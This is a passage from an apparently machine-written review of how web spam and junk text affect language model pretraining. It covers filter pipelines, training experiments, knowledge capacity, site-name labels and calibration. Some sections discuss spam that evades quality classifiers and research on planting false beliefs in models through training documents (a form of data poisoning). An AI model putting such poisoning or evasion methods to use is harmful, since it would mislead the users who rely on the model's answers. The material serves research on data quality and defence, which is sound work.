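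Rewriting a page before filtering can also get it past a quality classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted pages to resemble Wikipedia articles and rescored them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. About 7% of the pages passed only after reformatting.

Changing the style didn't get most pages past the filter. But spammers can produce text so cheaply that a 7% success rate might be worthwhile if they had a reason to target training corpora. Ordinary spammers want search rankings, and might imitate an encyclopedia because they think search engines prefer that style.

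### Two recent pipelines

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and the filters used on its web data. The filtering rules mostly follow DCLM's. They remove very short and very long pages, pages with too few letters and digits, and pages with too much internal repetition. Two more rules target sentences with many capitalized words and sentences that match a list of junk patterns. These rules remove 76% of the documents, and the English filter removes another 2.5%.

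The second figure is small partly because of the order in which the filters run. Language identification is slow, so the developers recommend running it last, after the rules have removed many of the pages it would have rejected. The figures therefore don't measure how much each filter could remove alone.

Quality classifiers then score the remaining text, and Graf and colleagues explain that the score a page needs depends on its topic. A single threshold for all topics can remove nearly all the pages on one of them. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, cut fashion and beauty from 2.4% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus to 0.3%. Separate thresholds for each topic prevent this, but may let in more spam on topics where much of the writing is commercial. In Graf and colleagues' simulation of the pipeline, 5.5% of planted text survived the filters.

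CuraWeb's developers loosened the rules further because they concluded that the usual ones delete too much. They calculated that the standard thresholds would have kept only 32.6% of their documents, so they halved the minimum length to 25 words and dropped the requirement for common English words. They also exempted pages on mathematics, science and programming from the rules. The table shows how many documents were left after each step.

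| Step | Documents left (billions) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 184.9 | – |
| Removal of exact copies | 41.4 | 22% |
| Blocklist | 39.1 | 94% |
| Loosened rules | 34.2 | 87% |
| Quality model | 23.2 | 68% |

Looser rules leave more spam for the quality model to remove. It scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any document that scores badly on even one of them. This tends to remove keyword stuffing and unfinished template pages. The blender review might well pass, because a made-up product test can meet all four criteria.

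### What filters remove by mistake

The Gopher team avoided quality classifiers because they worried that a classifier trained on approved text, such as Wikipedia, would favor some groups of people and remove the dialects of others. Dolma's developers object to the term "quality filter" because they think it doesn't properly describe what such filtering does to a dataset.

In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, two quality classifiers removed personal "about" pages at a higher rate than spam. These pages made up 1.1% of the tokens before quality filtering, 0.4% after DCLM's classifier and 0.2% after FineWeb-Edu's. Only about 5% of their text survived the first classifier and under 3% the second. The classifiers favor text that answers questions or teaches school subjects, and a page on which a retired nurse introduces herself and her garden does neither. Lucy and colleagues (2024) used such pages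 to measure whose writing quality filters favor, comparing website creators by topic, region and occupation.

Filters can also change which people a corpus mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to English documents from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl and counted the people named in what each filter removed. A list of obscene words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The researchers conclude that filtering affects women most.

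Their results for quality filters showed the opposite pattern. A classifier that favored text like the pages Reddit users share removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of the mentions of Western women. The quality filters also removed far more mentions of every group than the word list did, so which group loses the most mentions depends on the filters a developer combines.

Many classifiers are trained on English examples and give unreliable scores to pages in other languages. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005. A quality classifier from Nvidia favored English instead, giving the typical non-English host 0.37 and the typical English host 0.49. Neither gap is likely to reflect the quality of the writing. Depending on the classifier, a developer who applied one to a multilingual corpus might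 let in large amounts of non-English spam or throw out good pages in a small language.

The main argument for accepting such losses is that the web contains much more text than most training runs use. Wettig and colleagues needed 30 billion tokens out of 200 billion, so any selection method would have left out 85% of the corpus. A random selection would have contained over four times as much spam as the one made with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Filtering also improves benchmark scores. When it removes a good page about a common subject, many similar pages usually remain.

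The argument is much weaker for a dialect or a small language, where the lost pages may have no substitutes and an English benchmark won't detect the loss. Keeping the rejected text is a partial remedy. *FLUX* puts pages that fail its English test into a separate multilingual collection, so that developers can filter them later with tools made for those languages.

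## Training experiments on filtering, junk text and knowledge

To measure how a filter affects a model, researchers train two or more models that are identical except for their training text, then give them the same tests. The models usually train on the same number of tokens, so any difference in scores comes from the text or from chance. Because training is expensive, most experiments use models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and many include only one model per corpus.

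Almost none of these experiments vary spam alone. They compare a corpus with the part a filter kept, and the discarded part contains menus, foreign-language pages, personal blogs and unfinished pages as well as spam. The effect of the spam itself can therefore only be inferred.

### Filters and test scores

Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each. They trained the baseline model on a random sample of their corpus, which they had already cleaned with rules and deduplication, and two others on the pages that FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers scored highest. They tested all the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, ARC-Easy covers grade-school science, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives percentages of correct answers,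 except in the last column.

| Training text | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.3 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 34.3 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| DCLM's classifier | 33.4 | 71.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 14.0 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, in this case unused text from the baseline corpus. A model with a perplexity of 12 is about as uncertain as one choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Both models trained on filtered data answered questions better but predicted ordinary web text worse.

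Very little of the improvement in scores is likely to come from removing spam. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut spam from 2.2% of the tokens to 0.5%. If spam is merely useless, replacing that much of it is like training on 1.7% more useful text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a similar model on 240 billion tokens instead of 160 billion, an increase of 50%, and its average score rose by 1.0 point. If every equal percentage increase in text adds the same number of points, then 1.7% more text adds

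$$1.0 \times \frac{\ln 1.017}{\ln 1.5} \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

FineWeb-Edu's classifier produced a total gain of 2.6 points. DCLM's classifier left nearly three times as much spam in the training text as FineWeb-Edu's did, but the model trained on that text had a higher average score. The 0.04 estimate would be too low if spam actively damages a model, which this comparison doesn't rule out.

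Most of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to come from favoring certain topics and formats. The classifier raised science and technology from 4.1% of the text to 15.8%, and encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. Wettig and colleagues trained another model on text with the same mix of topics and formats, but chose the pages within each category at random. That model averaged 53.8%, achieving 84% of the classifier's gain. The same experiment with DCLM's mix reproduced only about a third of the gain, so DCLM's classifier must do more to pick out good pages within a category.

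To find the best mixture, the researchers also trained 512 tiny models, each on a different mixture of formats, and fitted a statistical model that predicted test performance from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted result on each test. The mixture for MMLU contained no spam, while the one for HellaSwag contained 1.3% spam, about three-fifths of spam's share in the corpus, and a great many tutorials.

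The 1.3% is weak evidence that spam helps with anything. The search favored mixtures close to the original corpus, so some spam could remain only because removing it made little difference. The researchers also warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise. For example, listicles made up 2.0% of the mixture for MMLU and 2.5% of the one for HellaSwag, but 5.7% of the mixture meant to serve both tests.

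Filtering also helped in other comparisons, but the best filter was not always the same. Li and colleagues, who developed CuraWeb, trained identical 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora.

| Corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| DCLM | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.7 | 36.3 |
| Dolma 3 | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3 | 28.0 |

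FineWeb-Edu came last here on MMLU, where chance would give 25%, although its classifier had produced the best MMLU score in Wettig and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues attribute this to narrow selection, noting that three topics account for 48% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, compared with 26.5% for the top three in CuraWeb. CuraWeb is their own corpus, and they designed its selection to favor knowledge and reasoning. Still, its lead over DCLM was about the same when they extended both runs to a trillion tokens.

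In one test, leaving out the step that finds pages built from a common template lowered scores throughout training. Such pages are often legitimate, but doorway pages, a form of spam, have the same structure, so removing them probably helps too.

*TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a similar advantage from a different filtering method. Models of several sizes trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tests than models trained on a random selection. But in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao (2021) found that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. He suggested that a quality score only approximates how useful text is, so selecting too hard for a high score eventually yields less useful text.

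### When no filter works best

In most of these comparisons, training stops after a fixed number of tokens, so every poor page takes the place of a better one. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite case, in which computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They concluded that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter the data.

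The researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from a pool of 240 trillion Common Crawl tokens and made five filtered versions. A filter for English kept 28% of the text, one for repetition kept 45%, and a rule requiring two common English words kept 50%. A fuller set of rules, modeled on the RefinedWeb corpus, kept 13%. DCLM's complete pipeline kept 2.1%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the same text many times, and compared the best result from each.

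A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the four more loosely filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. The main measure was average loss, or prediction error, on three other text collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written documents. Scores on question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

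DCLM's pipeline left only 14 million tokens, which might explain its poor results. To check, the researchers trained models on 100 million tokens of DCLM text instead. The unfiltered sample still produced better results, but only with a large enough model and enough training.

The advantage of unfiltered text takes longer to appear as the pool grows. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through a 10-billion-token sample. The largest sample, 15 times the size of the smallest, therefore needed about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook the RefinedWeb version on the largest sample.

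Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would win at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The usual approximation for the computation is

$$C = 6MN$$

where *M* is the number of parameters and *N* is the number of tokens processed. Four passes through the pool would be 960 trillion tokens, so a budget of 10<sup>30</sup> operations implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. With a less extreme ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and go through the pool some 42 times. Both figures come from extending the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any the researchers tested, and only against the RefinedWeb rules.

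### How both results can hold

Wettig and colleagues had 200 billion tokens and needed 30 billion, so they could train their models without repeating a page. Training for 100 billion tokens on the 14 million tokens that DCLM's pipeline kept would repeat each page about 7,000 times. Earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes. After enough repetition, training on a new mediocre page helps a model more than another pass over a good one.

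The choice of filter depends on how much computing power and text a developer has. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared filtered corpora at various computing budgets. When the budget was low, repeating strictly filtered text could beat training on a larger, more loosely filtered corpus. Goyal and colleagues (2024) had already argued, based on experiments with image-and-text models, that developers should filter less strictly as computing power grows.

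Model size also matters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad text with components that barely interact with those it uses for good text, whereas a small model lacks the capacity to separate them. They proved a version of this for a simple linear model learning several tasks whose inputs never overlap. The model learns every task without interference if it has enough capacity, but otherwise some error remains however long it trains.

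The experiment is less informative about spam than its conclusion suggests, because the researchers did not add spam back on its own. The English filter alone removed 72% of the text, much of it presumably ordinary writing in other languages, and the benefit of unfiltered data could come mostly from that writing.

The samples also contained few of the duplicates that make spam so common. The smallest sample was one 360,000th of the pool. A passage that occurred 61,000 times in the full pool, as the wedding passage did in C4, would probably not appear in that sample. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their samples contain fewer duplicates, but do not expect this to change the general conclusion.

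### Noise and false claims

The researchers also added two kinds of junk on purpose: random strings drawn from 10,000 made-up words, and additional web pages with their words in random order. They added up to eight times as much shuffled text as original text. Both kinds made a 15-million-parameter model worse. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where the researchers expect it would also have done better with more training.

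Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words tend to appear together. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". Random strings contain nothing to learn, but they did less harm to larger models. Ru and colleagues (2025), whose work Mohri and colleagues cite, trained models on text that included random integers and found only a small drop in performance.

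A model can easily recognize this kind of junk after a few words of a shuffled page and adjust its predictions. It has no evidence of the disorder when predicting the first word, and the model trained on shuffled text lost its advantage there.

False statements in normal prose are a different problem, and Mohri and colleagues expect them to do harm. They describe the effect with a model that answers a question by weighing similar examples in its training text. If *p* is the share of those examples with the right answer, filtering changes it to

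$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r}$$

where *r* is the share of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right ones that it keeps. Suppose half the pages about a blender are accurate. A filter that keeps 10% of the accurate pages and 5% of the inaccurate ones has *r* = 0.5 and raises the accurate share to 67%. A filter that prefers polished sales writing might keep 10% of the accurate pages and 20% of the inaccurate ones. Then *r* = 2, and the accurate share falls to 33%. Filtering for style can therefore make a model less accurate when the false pages are the better written ones.

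To see how common false statements are, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages that matched questions from MMLU and had a language model judge them. For each astronomy question, they found an average of 2.03 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. Supporting pages were also at least ten times as common as contradicting ones in the other three subjects, religion, college biology and medical genetics. These ratios may not apply to subjects such as diet pills or mattresses, where more people can earn commissions by misleading others.

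### How many facts a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how junk affects a model's knowledge by generating biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because Allen-Zhu and Li chose these details at random, they could calculate exactly how much information each biography contained.

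A fact with *n* equally likely values takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits to store. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers. The employer determines the place of work, so that adds nothing, and a random choice between two pronouns adds one bit:

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

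The researchers trained models on different numbers of biographies and calculated from the models' accuracy how many bits they must have stored. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times during training, usually in different wordings, and about 1 bit when it came up 100 times. These figures barely depended on the models' shape or the kind of facts. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold roughly 4 million biographies at 1,000 repetitions per fact, or 2 million at 100.

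The models could also use this knowledge. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could generally answer the same questions about the other half.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of junk by mixing the useful biographies with junk biographies from a pool of 100 million people. Junk made up seven-eighths of the tokens, and each junk person appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The researchers trained for eight times as long so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. The table converts their results to approximate bits of useful knowledge per parameter.

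| Times each useful fact came up | Other text | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 | Varied junk | 0.05 |
| 300 | Varied junk | 0.33 |
| 600 | Varied junk | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | Varied junk | 0.77 |
| 100 | Repetitive junk | 1 |
| 100 | Varied junk, with a marker on useful text | 0.5 |
| 300 | Varied junk, with a marker on useful text | 1 |

If each person appears 100 times in the training data, junk text would cut the number of people a 100-million-parameter model can store facts about from about 2 million to about 100,000. Longer training recovers much of this loss but takes far more compute. Even with 1,000 appearances, the models stored less than half of the 2 bits per parameter they could store without junk.

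The repetitive junk consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated in many wordings, and it did no harm, presumably because a model learns so few facts quickly and then has little more to learn from them. This result suggests that thousands of pages built on the wedding template would do little damage to a model's knowledge, even if it memorizes the passage. A catalog of constantly varying serial numbers is more like the harmful junk. Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial number of a random product as an example of information not worth learning.

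These results do not contradict those of Mohri and colleagues, since the two teams used very different junk. One used random strings, which look nothing like normal writing, and the other used junk biographies with the same form as the useful ones. Nothing in the biographies indicated which people would appear again. Among web pages, the handbag doorway page is closer to the random strings, and the invented blender review is closer to the junk biographies. Quality filters more easily remove junk that doesn't resemble normal writing, so the spam left in a corpus is probably harder for a model to separate from good text.

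Junk made up 87.5% of the data in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, while recognizable spam makes up about 2% of a cleaned English corpus, so we can't tell from their results how much a model loses at 2%. Real pages also mix useful and useless facts, and many facts appear on both good and bad sites.

### Site addresses as labels

The last two rows of the table point to a remedy. Allen-Zhu and Li placed a special token at the start of every useful biography. The models were given no indication of what the token meant, but they learned during training to prioritize storing the text it marked. This reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 appearances per fact, there was no loss compared with training on clean text with 100 appearances per fact.

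The researchers compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that developers could put each page's site name in front of its text. They did not test this on real pages, but Gao and colleagues did, with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the name of its site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model learns to predict the text that follows the name, but not the name itself. For the last 10%, the site names are left out so that the model also learns to work without them.

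A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so training with site names took a third less text. The method also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it worked on C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, although they argue that chance variation is small.

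The final 10% of training, which leaves out site names, is essential. A model trained with site names throughout averaged only 50.3% on test questions without them.

Gao and colleagues then varied the labels to find out what the model was learning from them.

| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Ending of the address only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Site name for the most common 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4 |
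| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Site name | 56.7 |
| Random code for each site | 56.7 |

A random code like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" worked as well as the real name. Such a code has no reputation, so the benefit must come from grouping pages that belong together. The model may learn that some groups are more useful than others, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose, or the groups may help it organize what it learns. The researchers do not know which explanation is right.

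Adding a web address to the prompt can also change the finished model's output. The model answered 60.9% of commonsense questions correctly when they followed the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when they followed the address of the message board 4chan. A made-up address such as factquizmaster.com also improved results. In unprompted writing, a Wikipedia address greatly reduced toxic language.

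A model that treats text from a message board differently from text on a trivia site could probably learn to treat text from a known spam site differently too. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and site labels would probably have the same weaknesses as blocklists. A sponsored page on a newspaper's site would get the newspaper's label, and the training data would contain few examples from each site in a private blog network.

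### Continued training on social media posts

Training a finished model on junk may affect it differently from mixing junk into its corpus from the start. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied finished models in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took four instruction-tuned models, continued pretraining them on posts from Twitter (now X), and then repeated a small amount of instruction tuning.

The study defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Under the second, a language model sorted posts by content and style, and put clickbait, exaggerated claims and conspiracy theories in the junk group. Three graduate students sorted a sample by the same criteria, and the model's labels agreed with theirs 76% of the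 time.

The table shows how one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored on difficult grade-school science questions when it had to reason step by step. With the same instruction tuning but no added posts, it answered 77.2% correctly.

| Junk in the added text | Short, popular posts | Posts with poor content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 |
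| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 |

The model also became much worse at finding information in long texts. In most of its wrong answers, it skipped the reasoning and answered immediately, as one might expect after training on short posts. But length is only part of the explanation, since the difference between junk and control was 16.6 points when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone.

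More instruction tuning did not fully repair the damage. After tuning on 50,000 examples, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, the model still scored 17.3 points lower on the science questions than the version without added posts. Further pretraining on C4 helped less. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is more than a change in answer format, at least for the amounts of training they tried.

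The second column of scores is more relevant to web spam, because commercial spam has more in common with clickbait than with a popular joke. Those scores fell only when the added text was entirely junk. When 20% of the added posts were better ones, the model did as well as it had without any added posts, so spam that makes up about 2% of a corpus and is spread throughout it should have far less effect than this experiment might suggest. Each run added only about 1.2 million tokens, all at the end of training, where new text can have an outsized effect. Even the control posts in the first experiment lowered the model's score by five points.

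Bad text early in training may have some use. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kenneth Li and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. The paper argues that a model pretrained on toxic text represents toxicity more clearly, which makes it easier for developers to remove the toxic behavior later. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for sales talk.

### Training on machine-written text

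As spammers switch to chatbots, more of the text in new crawls comes from earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before, and found that the later ones lost the rarer parts of the original data, an effect called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that such experiments replace the human text in every generation, whereas machine-written text on the web mostly adds to what is already there. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so training on the whole archive is closer to adding text than to replacing it. Developers who rely on recent crawls, perhaps to cover new products, move closer to replacement, because older human-written pages cannot describe products that did not yet exist.

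The experiments on unfiltered data do not settle this dispute because Mohri and colleagues used pages collected before 2023. They expect the share of AI-written text to grow and consider its effect unclear. Spam also differs from the text in a typical collapse experiment because the spammer chooses the subject and tells the chatbot what to recommend. A thousand articles praising one blender might change what a model writes about blenders without harming its grammar or general knowledge.

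## Theory and measurements of calibration on spam-heavy subjects

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Pretraining pushes a model's confidence to match how often statements appear in its training text, and that text may be wrong. If a thousand articles praise one blender and most are advertisements, a model can predict such articles well and still be wrong about how good the blender is.

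### What training rewards

Suppose the words "The quietest blender comes from" occur many times in a corpus, and brand *c* follows them with frequency *q(c)*. Each time, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the brand that came next. If it gives each brand the probability *p(c)*, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -\sum_c q(c)\log p(c) = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, *H(q)*, measures how varied the text is and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. A model therefore gets the lowest loss by reproducing the frequencies in the text.

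Suppose that where the training text identifies the quietest blender, brand A is named in 70% of cases and brand B in 30%. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. If laboratory tests show that B's blender is the quietest, a model that gave B a probability of 0.99 would be right about blenders, but its loss on the text would be 3.23, and further training on the same text would push its probability for A back toward 0.7.

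Real models never reach the exact minimum of their loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is still close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its predictions would reduce that loss by much.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, nearly all the models without instruction tuning, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

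Those tests compared answers to trivia and mathematics questions with the truth. The theory predicts good results on them only if the training text mostly agrees with the truth. That agreement is plausible for the academic subjects that Mohri and colleagues checked, but much less certain for products that people earn commissions on.

An average over a general benchmark could also hide the problem. If, on 2% of the questions, a model were 70% confident and always wrong, but it were perfectly calibrated on the rest, its average confidence would exceed its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

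### Spam's share of a context

The effect of spam on a prediction depends on how much of the relevant text is spam. For a context *x*, such as the phrase about quiet blenders, the frequencies that the model learns are a mixture:

$$p(c \mid x) = s\,p_{\text{spam}}(c \mid x) + (1-s)\,p_{\text{other}}(c \mid x)$$

Here *s* is spam's share of the places where *x* occurs, which can be very different from its share of the corpus. If spam makes up 2% of all tokens and *x* is *r* times as common in spam as in other text, then

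$$s = \frac{0.02\,r}{0.02\,r + 0.98}$$

*s* is 2% when *r* is 1, 17% when *r* is 10, and 70% when *r* is about 114. A ratio that high is quite possible for an obscure kitchen appliance that few people write about except to sell it, but implausible for the capital of France, which appears in all sorts of writing.

If affiliate links are a proxy for spam, the figures from Bevendorff and colleagues give a rough estimate of *r* for product reviews as a whole. Pages with affiliate links made up 2.35% of all pages and 18% of the research engine's results, which corresponds to an *r* of about 9. The value for individual products could be far above or below that average.

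If a corpus's pages about a product are 700 copies of an advertiser's template, all naming brand A, and 300 independent pages, all naming brand B, then *s* is 0.7 and so is the trained probability of A. If deduplication reduces the 700 copies to one, the probability of A falls to 1/301, or about 0.003. But if the advertiser varied the wording enough for 100 versions to survive, the probability falls only to 0.25.

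Calibration has to be judged over many such products. If a model assigns a 70% probability to the advertised brand being the best for each of 100 products, and that brand is the best for ten of them, the model's confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 10%.

The underlying mistake is to count copies of a claim as independent sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that journalists' two-source rule counts independent sources rather than publications. The paper uses duplication as evidence of how many sources support a claim. Ordinary deduplication discards that evidence along with the copies.

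The calculation treats each context separately, weights every page equally, and covers only pretraining. Real models carry patterns from one context to another, may learn to discount some sources, and go through instruction tuning after pretraining.

### Contradictory claims in the training text

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the frequency argument by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that came with both right and wrong solutions. In the main comparison, right and wrong solutions were equally common. For each problem, Krestnikov took the total probability of the correct solution and every wrong one that the program used to generate errors could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share. A model that simply matched the frequencies would score about 50%.

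| How the wrong solutions arose | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A random error in each problem | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| The same false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| An error that depended on a digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

Correct solutions gained some advantage over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule. The problems were new to the models, so they had applied the false rule beyond their training examples. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when the only alternative was the wrong solution that the pattern selected, so the low scores in the last row do not mean that the models preferred the wrong solution. Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had shifted toward the errors or were just less sure of the correct solution.

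Models preferred the false rule's solution in 72% of comparisons when such solutions made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Random errors were much less damaging. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give it.

An advertiser's template is like the consistent rule because every copy names the same brand. If 700 careless writers had each named a different wrong brand, B would still be the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.001 for each of the others. Krestnikov had to withdraw some earlier conclusions for a related reason. He had compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time, which makes a model look better at finding the truth whenever the errors take several forms.

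The correct solution did beat one of the consistent false rules, getting 55.6% in a model with 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov doesn't know why. His corpora were also mostly arithmetic and algebra, though a test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. When half the text consistently replaced names, such as "France" with "Japan", the models showed no preference for the real names.

The amount of false text also matters in experiments on already pretrained models. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining on statements about selected facts, varying the false share from 10% to 100%. According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, changed answers rose sharply as the false share grew. The experiment did not compare copied falsehoods with independent ones, so it can't show how much repeating one template contributes.

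### Learning which sources to trust

A model could do better than the mixture formula implies if it learned that some sources are unreliable. Allen-Zhu and Li showed, by marking useful biographies, that models can learn which text is worth storing. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether models can also learn whose claims to accept.

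Researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers that used only the aliases. Other training examples linked each alias to a name, and each began with one of two meaningless tags. The name always fit the answers after one tag and never did after the other. They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same tags but no questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag.

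The effect was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened when the tags predicted accuracy less consistently. The researchers could not explain why, in one test, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag.

Spam rarely comes with such a clear tag, but style may partly substitute for one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles and repeated equally often. The model favored facts written in newspaper style over those in social media style in 60.7% of comparisons, and facts in correctly spelled text over those in misspelled text in 59.5%.

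The researchers suggest that models favor text that shares features with text that usually agrees with the rest of the data. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts to two groups of made-up newspapers and had most of the other text agree with one group. The model came to prefer that group, even on facts that no other text mentioned. They also reversed its preference for newspaper style over novels by making the novels agree with the majority nine times out of ten.

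This tendency should help against clumsy spam on subjects where most of the text is sound. But a model with this tendency also gives more weight to a fake review that is well written, and spammers may have written most of the text about a niche product. A model that learned to give more weight to claims that agree with most pages would then give more weight to the advertiser's claims.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes another way a model might learn to separate true statements from false ones. In the training text for its small artificial model, true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and only later learned to tell true from false, which helped it predict what came next. Spam may do little to teach models this distinction,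 because spammers often surround one paid recommendation with accurate text copied from elsewhere.

Even an explicit warning may not stop a model from learning a false claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested disclaimers on false training documents, including one stating that somebody had inserted the document to make the model believe something false. The models could easily identify these documents as untrustworthy when asked, but training on them still made the models more likely to accept the claims. The disclaimers weakened this effect only for egregious falsehoods. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney et al., 2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make a model treat it as true.

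Claims learned in fine-tuning can also persist after rebuttal. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), fine-tuned models still held to a false fact after two rebuttals in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Models have similar trouble weighing sources that they read in a prompt. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a source's popularity affected models' answers more than its reliability, although both effects were weak. Repetition can override a model's preference for credible sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) shows that fine-tuning a small model on 1,500 pairs of conflicting claims, together with a prompt about credibility, greatly reduced this problem. This result does not show whether similar training would change what a model learns during pretraining.

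### Rare facts and repeated falsehoods

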